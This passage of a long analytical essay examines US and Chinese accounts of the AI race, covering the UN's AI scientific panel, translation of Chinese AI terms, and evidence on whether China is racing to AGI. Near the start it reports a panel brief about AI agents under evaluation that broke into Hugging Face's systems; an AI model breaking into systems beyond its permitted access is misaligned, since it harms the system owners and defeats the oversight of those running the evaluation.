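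In September the complaint became more specific. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties do not show that any finding is wrong. Four days earlier the panel had issued its first thematic brief, about agents under evaluation at OpenAI that broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) concludes that stopping those agents was no assurance that people can keep control of AI. This conclusion seems unfavorable to OpenAI, but Salvaggio thinks that frightening descriptions of AI serve as free advertising for the companies that make it. If praise and alarm can both suit a donor,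 readers cannot detect bias from the direction of a finding alone and need to see the declarations of interest.

Equality also depends on whether members can speak safely. Ukraine abstained in the February vote because it believed that the Russian nominee had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Every member has promised not to take instructions from any government, but that promise doesn't protect a member whose government or employer would punish her for contradicting it. Signed dissents would help readers but could put her at risk. The panel could instead report how many members disagreed and why, without naming them.

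### Approval by governments

The obvious model for the panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate research for the UN since 1988. Its scientists write the reports, but governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed one summary's charts of emissions growth in countries grouped by income. The charts stayed in the scientists' longer report, which far fewer officials read.

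This looks bad by Longino's conditions, because governments were using political power to decide what went into a summary of the science. The AI panel avoids this problem. Tucker and colleagues wondered whether states would filter its findings, but according to the panel's own pages, they are "not subject to UN review or approval". Speed is another advantage, since Oweke puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years, long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced.

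But one advantage of line-by-line approval is that a government that dislikes a sentence has to say which one and why, with the scientists there to reply. Once it has approved the text, it can't easily disown it. The United States rejected the AI panel before its members had written anything, and never had to say which claim about AI it thought was false.

Countries disagreed over the choice to keep governments out. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while Global North countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The North's position protected the scientists, but it also suited countries whose experts and companies already dominate the research the panel reviews.

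Governments have kept some power over the panel. They appointed its members, ruled out military questions and fund its work through voluntary contributions. In 2027 the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues on its present terms, so a member who wants it to survive has a reason to avoid offending too many governments.

### When one side refuses

A procedure does not become unfair just because one party rejects it. Otherwise any party could make any judge biased by refusing to take part. But the reasons for a refusal may point to a real fault, so they deserve the same scrutiny as the panel.

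The charge that the UN was trying to regulate AI has some basis but is mostly wrong, since the panel cannot make or enforce rules. The panel is also not allowed to be prescriptive, and its members come close to that when they write that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and when they call a UN platform for dialogue between governments and developers a "promising option".

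The charge of overreach is harder to dismiss. The panel's members write that they start from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum on transboundary risks of this scale", which the American representative denied. The members may well be right, but the panel is a party to this dispute and cannot settle it by assuming the answer.

The remaining reason, that AI will determine strategic competition, is the race account itself. A government that accepts that account will see little sense in letting a body where its rivals can vote decide who assesses the technology. China's support follows just as naturally from the application account, because a country that sells cheap, widely used models gains when the UN helps poorer countries adopt AI. If we discount Washington's objection because of its interest, we have the same reason to discount Beijing's approval. The 117 votes show that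 most governments that voted wanted the panel, but not that the panel is impartial.

There is slight evidence that a shared procedure can make an unwelcome message easier to accept. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported, without criticism, Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. When Amodei gave a similar warning ten weeks later, Chinese officials and state media treated it as a pretext. Unlike the panel, he had also asked for tighter chip controls, which may partly explain the different reaction. Still, a warning from a panel with two Chinese members is harder to dismiss as an American company's tactic.

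Longino's conditions apply to the people who exchange arguments, who in this case are researchers. The American vote did not stop the panel's two members from the United States, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, from taking part. A more serious gap is that nobody on the panel had the job of making the best case for the race account. The UN describes the members' expertise as technical AI, its applications and safety, and policy and ethics. A strategist who could explain how an economic lead becomes a military one would have had little to do there, because the resolution excludes military uses of AI from the panel's work. The panel could invite such people without Washington's consent, but the General Assembly would first have to lift that restriction.

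## Whether there are two separate accounts to stand outside

People often don't fit the assumption that each account belongs to one country and that a judge could stand between them. The UN panel would be making that assumption if it invited a strategist to argue the race account and then, as fairness would seem to require, someone from Beijing to argue the application account. Gao Wen, for example, the adviser who told a Hong Kong forum that development was paramount, also coauthored a 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI. According to Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Gao and his coauthors warned that such a system might improve itself until it far surpassed people, and that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". By 2024 Gao was describing AGI as a distant possibility.

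His views may well be consistent, since a person can believe that AGI is dangerous, that it is far off, and that it gives no reason to slow down today. But a judge who heard only the speech would think he held purely the application account, while one who read only the paper might think he sided with Amodei.

### One chip, four readings

In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026), Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder tested how far people within one country agree by comparing officials with the public in both the United States and China. They studied texts from the months after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as its American rivals and seemed to have needed far less computing power. The texts came from four sources: US government documents, articles on Xinhuanet (the website of China's state news agency), and discussions on Reddit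 and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. For each source, they identified the dominant way of describing the same physical things, including the chips on which DeepSeek had trained the model.

Those chips were H800s, which the American company Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell them in China under US export controls. A House committee accused Nvidia of "skirting" the controls and asked whether other, restricted chips had reached China through Singapore. A Xinhuanet article, however, said that Washington wanted to strangle Chinese industry and that DeepSeek had destroyed the illusion that chip controls could do it.

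Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users talked mainly about Nvidia's share price. The company had lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips.

The two governments disagreed about who was winning, but both treated the chip as a weapon in a contest between states. The engineers on Zhihu contradicted their own state media about how far China had freed itself from American technology, and their view was closer to the House committee's than to Xinhuanet's.

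Chinese opinion was similarly divided over slowing down AI. The experts Qi quoted in Global Times rejected American calls for a slowdown as an attempt at containment. Zhuang and Sheehan (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that China's technology and policy communities were skeptical but did not reject the idea outright, and that their reactions mirrored those in the United States.

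Some of the differences that Liu and Widder found probably reflect the occasion more than the speaker's beliefs. A congressman who owns Nvidia shares may talk about smuggling at a hearing and about the share price in private. Reddit also has many users outside the United States, and censorship limits what people can write on Zhihu. The article's claim that technology enthusiasts in both countries know the race is "unhinged" goes further than these comparisons support, because someone who watches Nvidia's share price may believe firmly in the race and have bought the shares for that reason.

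### How talk about a race produces evidence for it

Liu and Widder also argue that people cannot cleanly separate an account of AI from the chips and data centers it describes. Officials use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, then cite these as proof that the race is real. Liu and Widder call this cycle "discursive-material articulation". They build on the historian Paul Edwards, who showed that Cold War computers were both machines and metaphors. Military ambitions shaped the computers, which in turn made total surveillance and control seem achievable.

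With chips, the cycle begins when American officials decide that computing power will settle the contest and restrict what Nvidia can sell. Nvidia makes a weaker chip for China, a Chinese company does well with it, and officials conclude that the controls should be tighter. Similarly, investors who believe that more computing power produces more capable AI pay for data centers, and people then cite the data centers as a sign that the investors were right. R1 might have weakened this belief, but US officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build faster and dominate in energy.

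Each government's official account also depends on the other's actions for evidence. Xinhuanet can cite tighter controls from Washington as a new example of strangulation, and the House committee can cite a Chinese company's success despite those controls as a new reason for concern. Anyone checking either account against events therefore has to remember that people who believed the accounts caused some of those events.

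Liu and Widder go too far when they write that the race is "not a fact that the commentary describes". A bank run that starts with a rumor can still cost depositors their money. If talk of a race has led two governments to spend and restrict as racers would, then to that extent they are racing. The cycle also doesn't show that the belief behind it was false, since more computing power may indeed produce more capable models. Researchers can test that by training similar models with different amounts of computing power, but not by counting data centers, which only reflect what investors expect.

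### What Chinese readers learn of Western warnings

American ideas about AGI also reach China directly. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected mainland Chinese coverage of four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" calls for an American Manhattan Project. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that states could deter one another from building such systems. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a race between the United States and China. The fourth is Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026.

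In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) reports that 85 percent of the 61 main sources took no position on what they summarized. Duff estimates that coverage of Amodei's essay and "AI 2027" had more than a million readers. AI Era, an account on the messaging app WeChat with millions of followers, called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he describes the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat and has campaigned to keep advanced chips out of China.

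Many readers would not have learned that about him. All four essays discuss competition between the United States and China at length, but only 43 percent of the Chinese sources mentioned it. The share was 60 percent among sources on "AI 2027" and 18 percent among those on Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". AI Era published a timeline of "AI 2027" that omitted China.

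Duff thinks editors and contributors mostly made these cuts without instructions from the state. The originals are freely available in China, and some sources discussed the passages about China openly. Self-censorship probably played a part, but so did the audience, which was more interested in the technology than in geopolitics.

Duff calls the coverage serious and sympathetic, but summarizing an essay without comment does not imply agreement. The cuts also make agreement look easier than it is. An American who read the original and a Chinese reader who read the translation in Wall Street News might both find Amodei wise. They would agree about AI escaping human control, but only the American would know that Amodei counted the Chinese government among the main dangers. Anyone who measured overlap by asking them both about "Amodei's essay" would overestimate it.

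### What Chinese users and developers take from Silicon Valley

People can also borrow in the opposite way, keeping the word and dropping the warning. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* studies "Way to AGI", a collection of guides and documents that Chinese AI enthusiasts have maintained since April 2023. By September 2025, more than 2 million people had visited it. Its front page had 4.5 million views, about twice as many as Wikipedia's article on artificial general intelligence over the same period.

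The contributors look mainly to Silicon Valley. Only seven of the 26 people on their list of AI leaders came from China, and the highest-ranked were Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman. Six of the seven articles they recommended to beginners were translations from English. They also recommended 129 foreign sources, most of them with ties to Silicon Valley. Since that list was limited to foreign sources, it is more informative that only three of the 129 were explicitly about AGI.

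The wiki's contributors hardly discussed AGI. Qian found two articles on it among hundreds of documents, both by the same author and mostly about business. Other pages taught people how to make a chatbot without writing code and how to earn money from it. Some users were graphic designers or real estate agents worried about their jobs. A translator who saw the wiki's name in a list of Chinese AI projects might report that millions of people in China were working toward AGI.

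Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, by contrast, reasons much like an American who believes in the race. In a blog post that Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu expects AI to match him within a year at the programming work he loves. He writes that if he stopped, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but his competitors are companies and the loss he fears most immediately is his own job.

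Liu Shengyu does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, because he thinks a few companies would then keep the benefits for themselves. He wants the best systems to be cheap and open to everyone. Anthropic does not want the Chinese government to have the most advanced AI. Both think it matters a great deal who gets ahead, which is central to the race account, but Liu's hope for cheap and open AI belongs to the application account.

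He does not speak for all his colleagues. One person told a reporter asking about DeepSeek's recruiting that Americans think China is trying to unseat them, but that young people had actually been inspired by advances such as OpenAI's. A Columbia Journalism Review interviewer later quoted the remark to the reporter.

### When *tongyong rengong zhineng* means AGI

Few Americans read Chinese, so how different the accounts seem to them depends partly on translators. The phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* has caused trouble because "general" can describe either how intelligent a system is or how many uses it has. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the problem is largely imaginary. Ben Goertzel popularized the English term "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese phrase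 for the same concept. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misconstrue "GAI".

Hannas and Chang say their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They conclude that "Both sides are talking the same endgame." Their evidence is a good reason to translate the phrase as "AGI" when the English letters follow it, but it does not show that the two sides share a goal, because people can use the same term for different things. Contributors to "Way to AGI," for example, used the English letters but wrote about chatbots for small businesses.

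Suppose a Chinese city announces a fund of 500 million yuan for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. One translator writes that the city will spend the money on AGI, and a congressional aide cites the fund as evidence that China is racing to build AGI. Another translator writes "general-purpose AI", and a colleague of the aide cites the same fund as evidence that China cares about applications. The two Americans now disagree about China because the translators chose different English terms for the same phrase, and neither American noticed.

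The list of projects the fund supports would be a better guide to translating the phrase than a dictionary. If most of the money goes to a laboratory trying to build a system with human-level abilities, "AGI" is right. If it goes to companies adapting one language model for banks, hospitals and factories, "general-purpose AI" is closer. If the announcement contrasts the phrase with *zhuanyong*, or special-purpose, AI, the writer may only mean a system that can do more than one job. And if the city officials kept the phrase vague because they wanted applications from both the laboratory and the banks, an honest translation would keep the Chinese phrase and add a note.

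### Safety, security and *anquan*

*Anquan* is harder to translate, because it can mean "safety" or "security" and Chinese officials often have both in mind. Sheehan explains that discussions of AI *anquan* can concern a system that escapes human control, hackers who break into a model, or a chatbot that writes about forbidden political subjects. For years Party leaders said that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Judging by the context, Sheehan thinks they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, though an American safety researcher could easily have heard a promise to keep AI under human control.

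*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compares what officials and technical experts in each country said about advanced AI. Major figures in both countries acknowledged extreme risks. But under Chinese standards for AI *anquan*, providers should also suspend users who try to generate "illegal, unhealthy information", and Chinese experts have discussed how AI might help people incite subversion. If diplomats sign a statement supporting "AI safety" in English and AI *anquan* in Chinese, the translation may hide a disagreement about censorship, even if they agree about dangerous machines.

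Translating *anquan* as "security" every time would cause the opposite mistake. Chinese computer scientists who study how to keep AI systems under human control would sound as if they worked for the censors, and an American researcher might refuse to meet people whose work closely resembled his own. Translators into Chinese can lose the distinction between the two English words. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a change of priorities. A translator who used *anquan* in both names would hide that change from Chinese readers.

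Sometimes the surrounding text is enough to show which meaning of *anquan* is intended. In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for new rules on AI *anquan* in a plan for economic and social policy. The official English translation is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan suggests a more direct translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a plan for binding rules. He thinks "safety" is right in both translations, because the clause appears alongside disasters, unsafe food and drugs, and biological hazards, while the document deals with AI-generated content elsewhere.

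Even so, Sheehan could not establish which dangers the leaders had in mind. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called for research on "frontier safety technology". The uncertainty was in the policy as well as the translation, and a translator who removed it would have made the leaders seem more decided than they were.

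A favorite saying of Chinese policy advisers also uses *anquan*. In Sheehan's translation, failing to develop is the greatest threat to "security". An American strategist would probably agree with that, since he thinks the same about his own country. If the translator chose "safety" instead, the same saying would sound like a direct rebuttal of Amodei, who thinks that developing too fast is the threat.

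### Differences that better translation would not remove

Some Chinese writers deliberately offer a rival account. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* describes an article by writers who predict a future of online abuse and political breakdown and blame it on the "profit-driven impulses of capital." They hope that DeepSeek and the socialist system behind it can create AI that serves society. Agreeing on what words mean would not resolve their disagreement with Bessent or Amodei.

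The Chinese account of AGI is less separate from the Western one than its proponents suggest. *The Fiction of “Socialist AI”*, a UCHRI research project, finds that Chinese companies and officials draw on Western models even as they claim a different path. Companies use socialist language to justify expanding for profit, and the state uses it to strengthen its authority. But the Chinese account can still conflict with the Western one even if it is insincere, and officials may come to feel bound by reasons they first gave without believing them.

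Policy priorities differ too. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different directions in which Chinese developers are racing to constraints on their industry and to Beijing's priorities. But *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which leaders have shifted their priorities between control and growth, depending on how strong they thought China's technology and economy were. A judge who took one year's official texts as "the Chinese account" might find them out of date the next year.

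Surveys suggest that ordinary people's attitudes also differ, though less simply than in the stereotypes. For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 52 people in Germany and 60 in China to each rate 15 of 71 possible developments in AI over the next decade for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The Chinese participants were more optimistic. Their ratings of risk and benefit predicted their overall ratings about equally strongly, with estimated coefficients of −0.46 for risk and +0.48 for benefit. Among the German participants, benefit counted about twice as much as risk, at +0.72 against −0.34.

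The Chinese participants were therefore more hopeful without caring less about risk. The samples were small and weren't chosen to represent either country, and German views may differ from American ones, so the figures are weak evidence about China and "the West". Brauner and colleagues also cite a much larger survey in 20 countries, in which attitudes to AI depended mainly on people's age, sex and education. A young engineer in Shenzhen may agree more about AI with a young engineer in Ohio than with older people in Shenzhen.

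*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) compared posts about chatbots and voice assistants and found legal and ethical worries, including AI rebellion, in 1.4 percent of posts on the Chinese site Weibo and 0.05 percent of posts on Twitter. Both shares are tiny, but the difference runs against the view, often repeated, that fear of losing control of AI is an American preoccupation. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"), reported in September that people in China saw this fear as a purely American problem and that Chinese developers dismissed the alarm as hypocrisy.

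Two months after Lin's article, the Party's theoretical journal Qiushi published an article warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in so authoritative a Chinese publication. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. It also raised another translation problem, because the Chinese term translated as "intelligence explosion" can suggest a looser "intelligence burst".

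Worry about jobs has also risen sharply in China over two years, according to Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as anyone can tell, senior officials. People in both countries increasingly have these fears, so the most lasting difference between the countries may be what their governments want to do about them.

### How much is misunderstanding?

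In 2020, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues from Europe and East Asia argued that mistrust between cultures comes more from misunderstanding, and less from fundamental disagreement, than people often suppose. One of their examples was China's social credit system, which was a set of separate programs, with most of the scores coming from financial institutions. Many people in the West believed that the state gave each of its 1.4 billion citizens a single score. They also found that Chinese writers often treated American life as typical of the whole West and missed how differently Europeans regulate privacy.

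Their most striking example was a goal in China's 2017 AI plan, which they translated as becoming "a primary AI innovation center" of the world by 2030. Some English versions had "the world's primary AI innovation center". Chinese has no articles, so translators had to decide whether the plan allowed for other centers. Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience, "By 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI", and added that the Chinese government had said so.

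Schmidt later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, among the people behind the chip controls of October 2022. These connections don't show that a mistranslated article caused the controls. Officials had other reasons for them, and a country that wants to be one of the world's main centers of AI by a fixed date is still a serious competitor.

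Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues expected some disagreements to remain even after misunderstandings were cleared up, over the relation between individuals and the state and over how closely civilian and military work should be connected. But people can often agree on a rule for different reasons. A Buddhist and a liberal may support the same human right although they disagree about what a person is. Pak-Hang Wong had objected that rules everyone can accept may have very little content. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a rule with several independent justifications can be sturdier than one based on a single philosophy.

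The argument by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues is strongest for questions such as privacy, where people on both sides had relied on outdated or simplified information. It is weaker for chips, where the two sides can understand each other and still want opposite things. When Amodei asks Washington to keep advanced chips from China and Beijing objects, better translation might make the exchange more polite, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interests. Chip controls made that conflict much sharper two years after the paper came out. Understanding can also reveal disagreements, as it would for a Chinese reader who saw the missing paragraph of Amodei's essay.

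### What overlap changes for the four answers

The overlap between Western and Chinese accounts makes detachment easier in one way. Davidson's argument about translation would suggest that an analyst already shares most of her concepts with the people she is judging. She can also remove some disagreements just by restoring an omitted paragraph or leaving *anquan* untranslated. But stepping back from both countries will not free her from ideas that circulate in both. If officials in Washington and Beijing both assume that chips decide a contest between states, a position midway between theirs will contain the same assumption. To notice it, she would need to consult the engineers on Zhihu, the investors on Reddit or someone who had never taken part in either country's discussion of AGI.

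The claim that no neutral judge exists can no longer rest on there being two separate national ways of thinking. Zhuangzi's argument never depended on that separation, and it applies just as well to a disagreement between Amodei and Sacks. It may even become harder to answer, because a judge from Brazil has probably read the same American essays as everyone else. The mixing of the two accounts is a bigger problem for MacIntyre's method, which asks whether a tradition fails by its own standards. When a DeepSeek researcher combines the logic of the race with the ideals of the application account, it is unclear whose standards should be used to judge his failures.

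Standpoint theory is more useful when it doesn't treat countries as standpoints. For example, the Zhihu engineers knew about CUDA because they had to program with it, and a bilingual reader can see what a translator cut by comparing both versions. The drawback is that people can no longer assume that one American and one Chinese witness will give them two different views.

The same problem affects procedures. Longino wanted critics who share some standards but not all their assumptions. Overlap makes it easier to find critics with shared standards but harder to find ones whose assumptions differ. Even with the UN panel's limit on nationalities, 40 people from 37 countries could all have learned what AGI is from the same four essays. The organizers could find this out only by asking the members what they had read and whom they disagreed with.

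## Whether facts can decide between the accounts

Since so many people mix the two accounts, a judge may get further by testing one claim that matters to both. The obvious candidate is "China is racing to AGI." The case for an American race depends partly on another country racing too, while people who hold the application account say China wants something else. The claim also seems factual. Analysts have argued about it since early 2025, and few have changed sides despite a good deal of new evidence.

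### The argument in 2025

In early 2025 an anonymous writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, presented the dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The two argued about China's intentions, specifically whether Chinese leaders, companies and investors were "AGI-pilled", meaning they believed AI would probably surpass people in essentially every kind of thinking within years rather than decades. The two did not debate whether China could succeed.

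The Believer pointed out that in spring 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, had called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The Skeptic replied that the phrase was ambiguous, but Party newspapers usually explain such announcements. A couple of months later, an article in People's Daily contrasted *tongyong rengong zhineng* with specialized AI, which suggested that the leaders had meant systems that can do several jobs. The industry ministry then used the same phrase for one focus of a funding round. The projects it described were data centers with 1,024 chips each, tiny by American standards, and the ministry grouped them with the metaverse.

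The Believer made a stronger case about companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had said "Our destination is AGI", and the head of Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. The Skeptic responded by comparing spending. Alibaba had promised about $52 billion over three years, or $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The Believer blamed American export controls for the gap and said Chinese companies would build bigger clusters if they could buy the chips. But by one estimate China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, and had spread them across many small clusters instead.

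The writer decided that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. Unlike most people in this dispute, the writer also said clearly what would change that verdict, namely the government or major investors pooling resources on a large scale while changing their public tone.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further than the Skeptic and argued that the story of a race was largely an American construction. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Loke contrasted China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Their best evidence was that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that current methods would be enough for AGI. The story's American origin is weaker evidence, because Americans could have a motive for telling it and still be right.

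Hannas and Chang, who had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI, disagreed. In an article for CSET, the Georgetown center where they work, they responded to opinion pieces by Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan, a retired American general. Both men had faulted the United States for its narrow focus on AGI and praised China for putting AI to use. Hannas and Chang agreed that American companies relied too much on large language models. But they wrote that China had "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI" and was following several routes at once, including large models, brain-inspired systems, brain-computer interfaces, and robots that learn from the physical world.

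Many of the scientists they cite think that the last of these routes is the most promising, which creates a problem for the Skeptic. CSET has also studied the city of Wuhan, where putting AI to work on real problems is supposed to help it become more general. If that is right, a traffic system that the Skeptic would count as a mere application might also be part of an AGI program. But if every application counts as work on AGI, nothing China does could count against the claim that it is working on AGI. A fair test of whether the traffic system is part of an AGI program would be whether anyone uses what it learns to train a more general system.

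### New evidence in 2026

In May 2026 DeepSeek was raising money from outside investors for the first time, and TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told them AGI research would come before profit. In late July, minutes of a four-hour meeting with investors appeared online. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang called AGI the "main quest". He thought models of the physical world were "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence, and expected self-improving AI to solve robotics later. His view is much closer to the American picture of AGI than to that of the scientists Hannas and Chang cite.

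Bloomberg had not verified the minutes when Fortune (2026) published its report. People familiar with the matter said Liang had put off a second round of fundraising, partly out of frustration at the posts. His frustration suggests the minutes were genuine, though forged minutes might also have frustrated him.

Thompson mentions the leak as one reason people are now less certain that China is not "AGI-pilled". It should make a judge more confident about DeepSeek, because a founder who tells investors that profits can wait is risking their money, while telling a newspaper risks very little. It should change her view of the government much less. The Believer had already quoted Liang on AGI in 2025, and the Skeptic had already conceded that some founders were ambitious. Liang also told the investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails, although he may have said so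 to assure them that he would be careful with their money. But a state-backed chip fund was due to take part in the first round, and if it did, public money went to a company that puts AGI before profit.

"Racing" may be the wrong word even for DeepSeek. Liang expects the United States to keep its lead for now, his researchers rarely work overtime, and ChinaTalk's writers thought he did not sound as if he were racing against time.

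Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot say that AGI is their goal, and other companies discuss recursive self-improvement with investors. But Chorzempa added that these companies see themselves as fast followers and expect American laboratories to solve the hard problems of safety and security first. Observers cannot tell from this strategy whether the companies plan to overtake the American laboratories later or just want an easier path.

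Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Washington think tank Brookings, takes the Skeptic's side on the government's aims. Testifying to a House committee in April, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI but wanted AI to strengthen many industries. He described several races: to make models more efficient, to get more people to use them, and to build them into machines. He did find a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but its purpose was to make the country self-sufficient in chips.

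In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast from June, Chan called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed with him that "race" was too simple a word. Edelman thought Americans mostly used talk of a race to justify policies after the fact, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh, but he also thought the idea of a race was "more baked into the dynamic in China", which does not. Asia Times (2026) reports an example from before the September summit, when Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in the global AI race. Their main evidence was that China had signed AI partnerships with 28 countries, so the race they were proud to be in was not a race to AGI.

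### What the two summits showed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and again in Shenzhen on November 19. The first meeting produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

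After the second meeting, Scott Bessent said in an interview that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account reports that Xi asked for AI to always remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

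The agreements are weak evidence that China is not racing, because countries in an arms race have even more reason than others to avoid accidents. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. Xi's call for safeguards is not much better evidence. *‘Under human control’* (2026), in The Business Times, reported that Xi urged safeguards at the September meeting while Trump resisted curbs. A leader who cared about safety would urge safeguards, but so would one whose companies were behind and who wanted the front-runner to slow down.

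### Who changed their minds

The Chinese investor Allen Zhu Xiaohu is the clearest convert. He had called people who believed in AGI "delusional", but said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". The analysts have mostly kept their views. ChinaTalk's article on the leaked minutes did not revisit the verdict of 2025. ChinaTalk did publish Qian's essay, which called Beijing "AGI-curious", suggesting a little more interest than the Skeptic had allowed. Chan gave the same answer in April and June, before the minutes appeared. Hannas and Chang never thought that China had given up on AGI, so they had nothing to retract after the leak. Chorzempa still described himself as an outlier in September.

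This is partly because they are talking about different people. Chan's main claim is about policymakers, Chorzempa's is about companies, and Hannas and Chang's is about scientists with state support, so all three could be right.

### Who is racing, and to what

"China is racing to AGI" can mean at least three things. If it means that some leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, it is true. If it means that the state pays for research that the scientists involved regard as a route to AGI, it is probably true. If it means that China's leaders have put reaching AGI ahead of their other goals, there is little evidence for it. Americans who call for a national program in response usually mean the last, but much of the evidence they can quote, such as Liang's remarks, supports only the first.

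A further difficulty is that people define "AGI" differently. ChinaTalk's writer meant AI that surpasses people at essentially every kind of thinking. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, meant AI that can do more than 80 percent of what people can do. Wu expected it to create the world's largest industry, since wages make up half of the world's economic output. Somebody could pursue AGI in Wu's sense for the money, without thinking about a decisive strategic advantage. Edelman thinks it is arguable that a form of AGI already exists, in which case the race to AGI would already be over.

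The September summit made the vocabulary more confusing. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In the Chinese account of the November meeting, Trump wants to cooperate on farm products, energy and super intelligence, while Xi still talks about AI. "Super intelligence" is now as ambiguous as *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A researcher who counts how often officials mention superintelligence will find a sudden increase in late 2026 and might easily mistake it for a change in what governments are trying to build.

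Racing means trying to arrive first and giving up other things for speed, not just moving in the same direction as someone else. In 2023 Baidu showed its chatbot ERNIE in March but had to wait months for the internet regulator's permission to release it to the public. The delay is better evidence of the government's priorities at the time than a vice premier's promise that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", because the promise required no sacrifice, while the delay held Baidu back for months.

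### Fact, forecast and value

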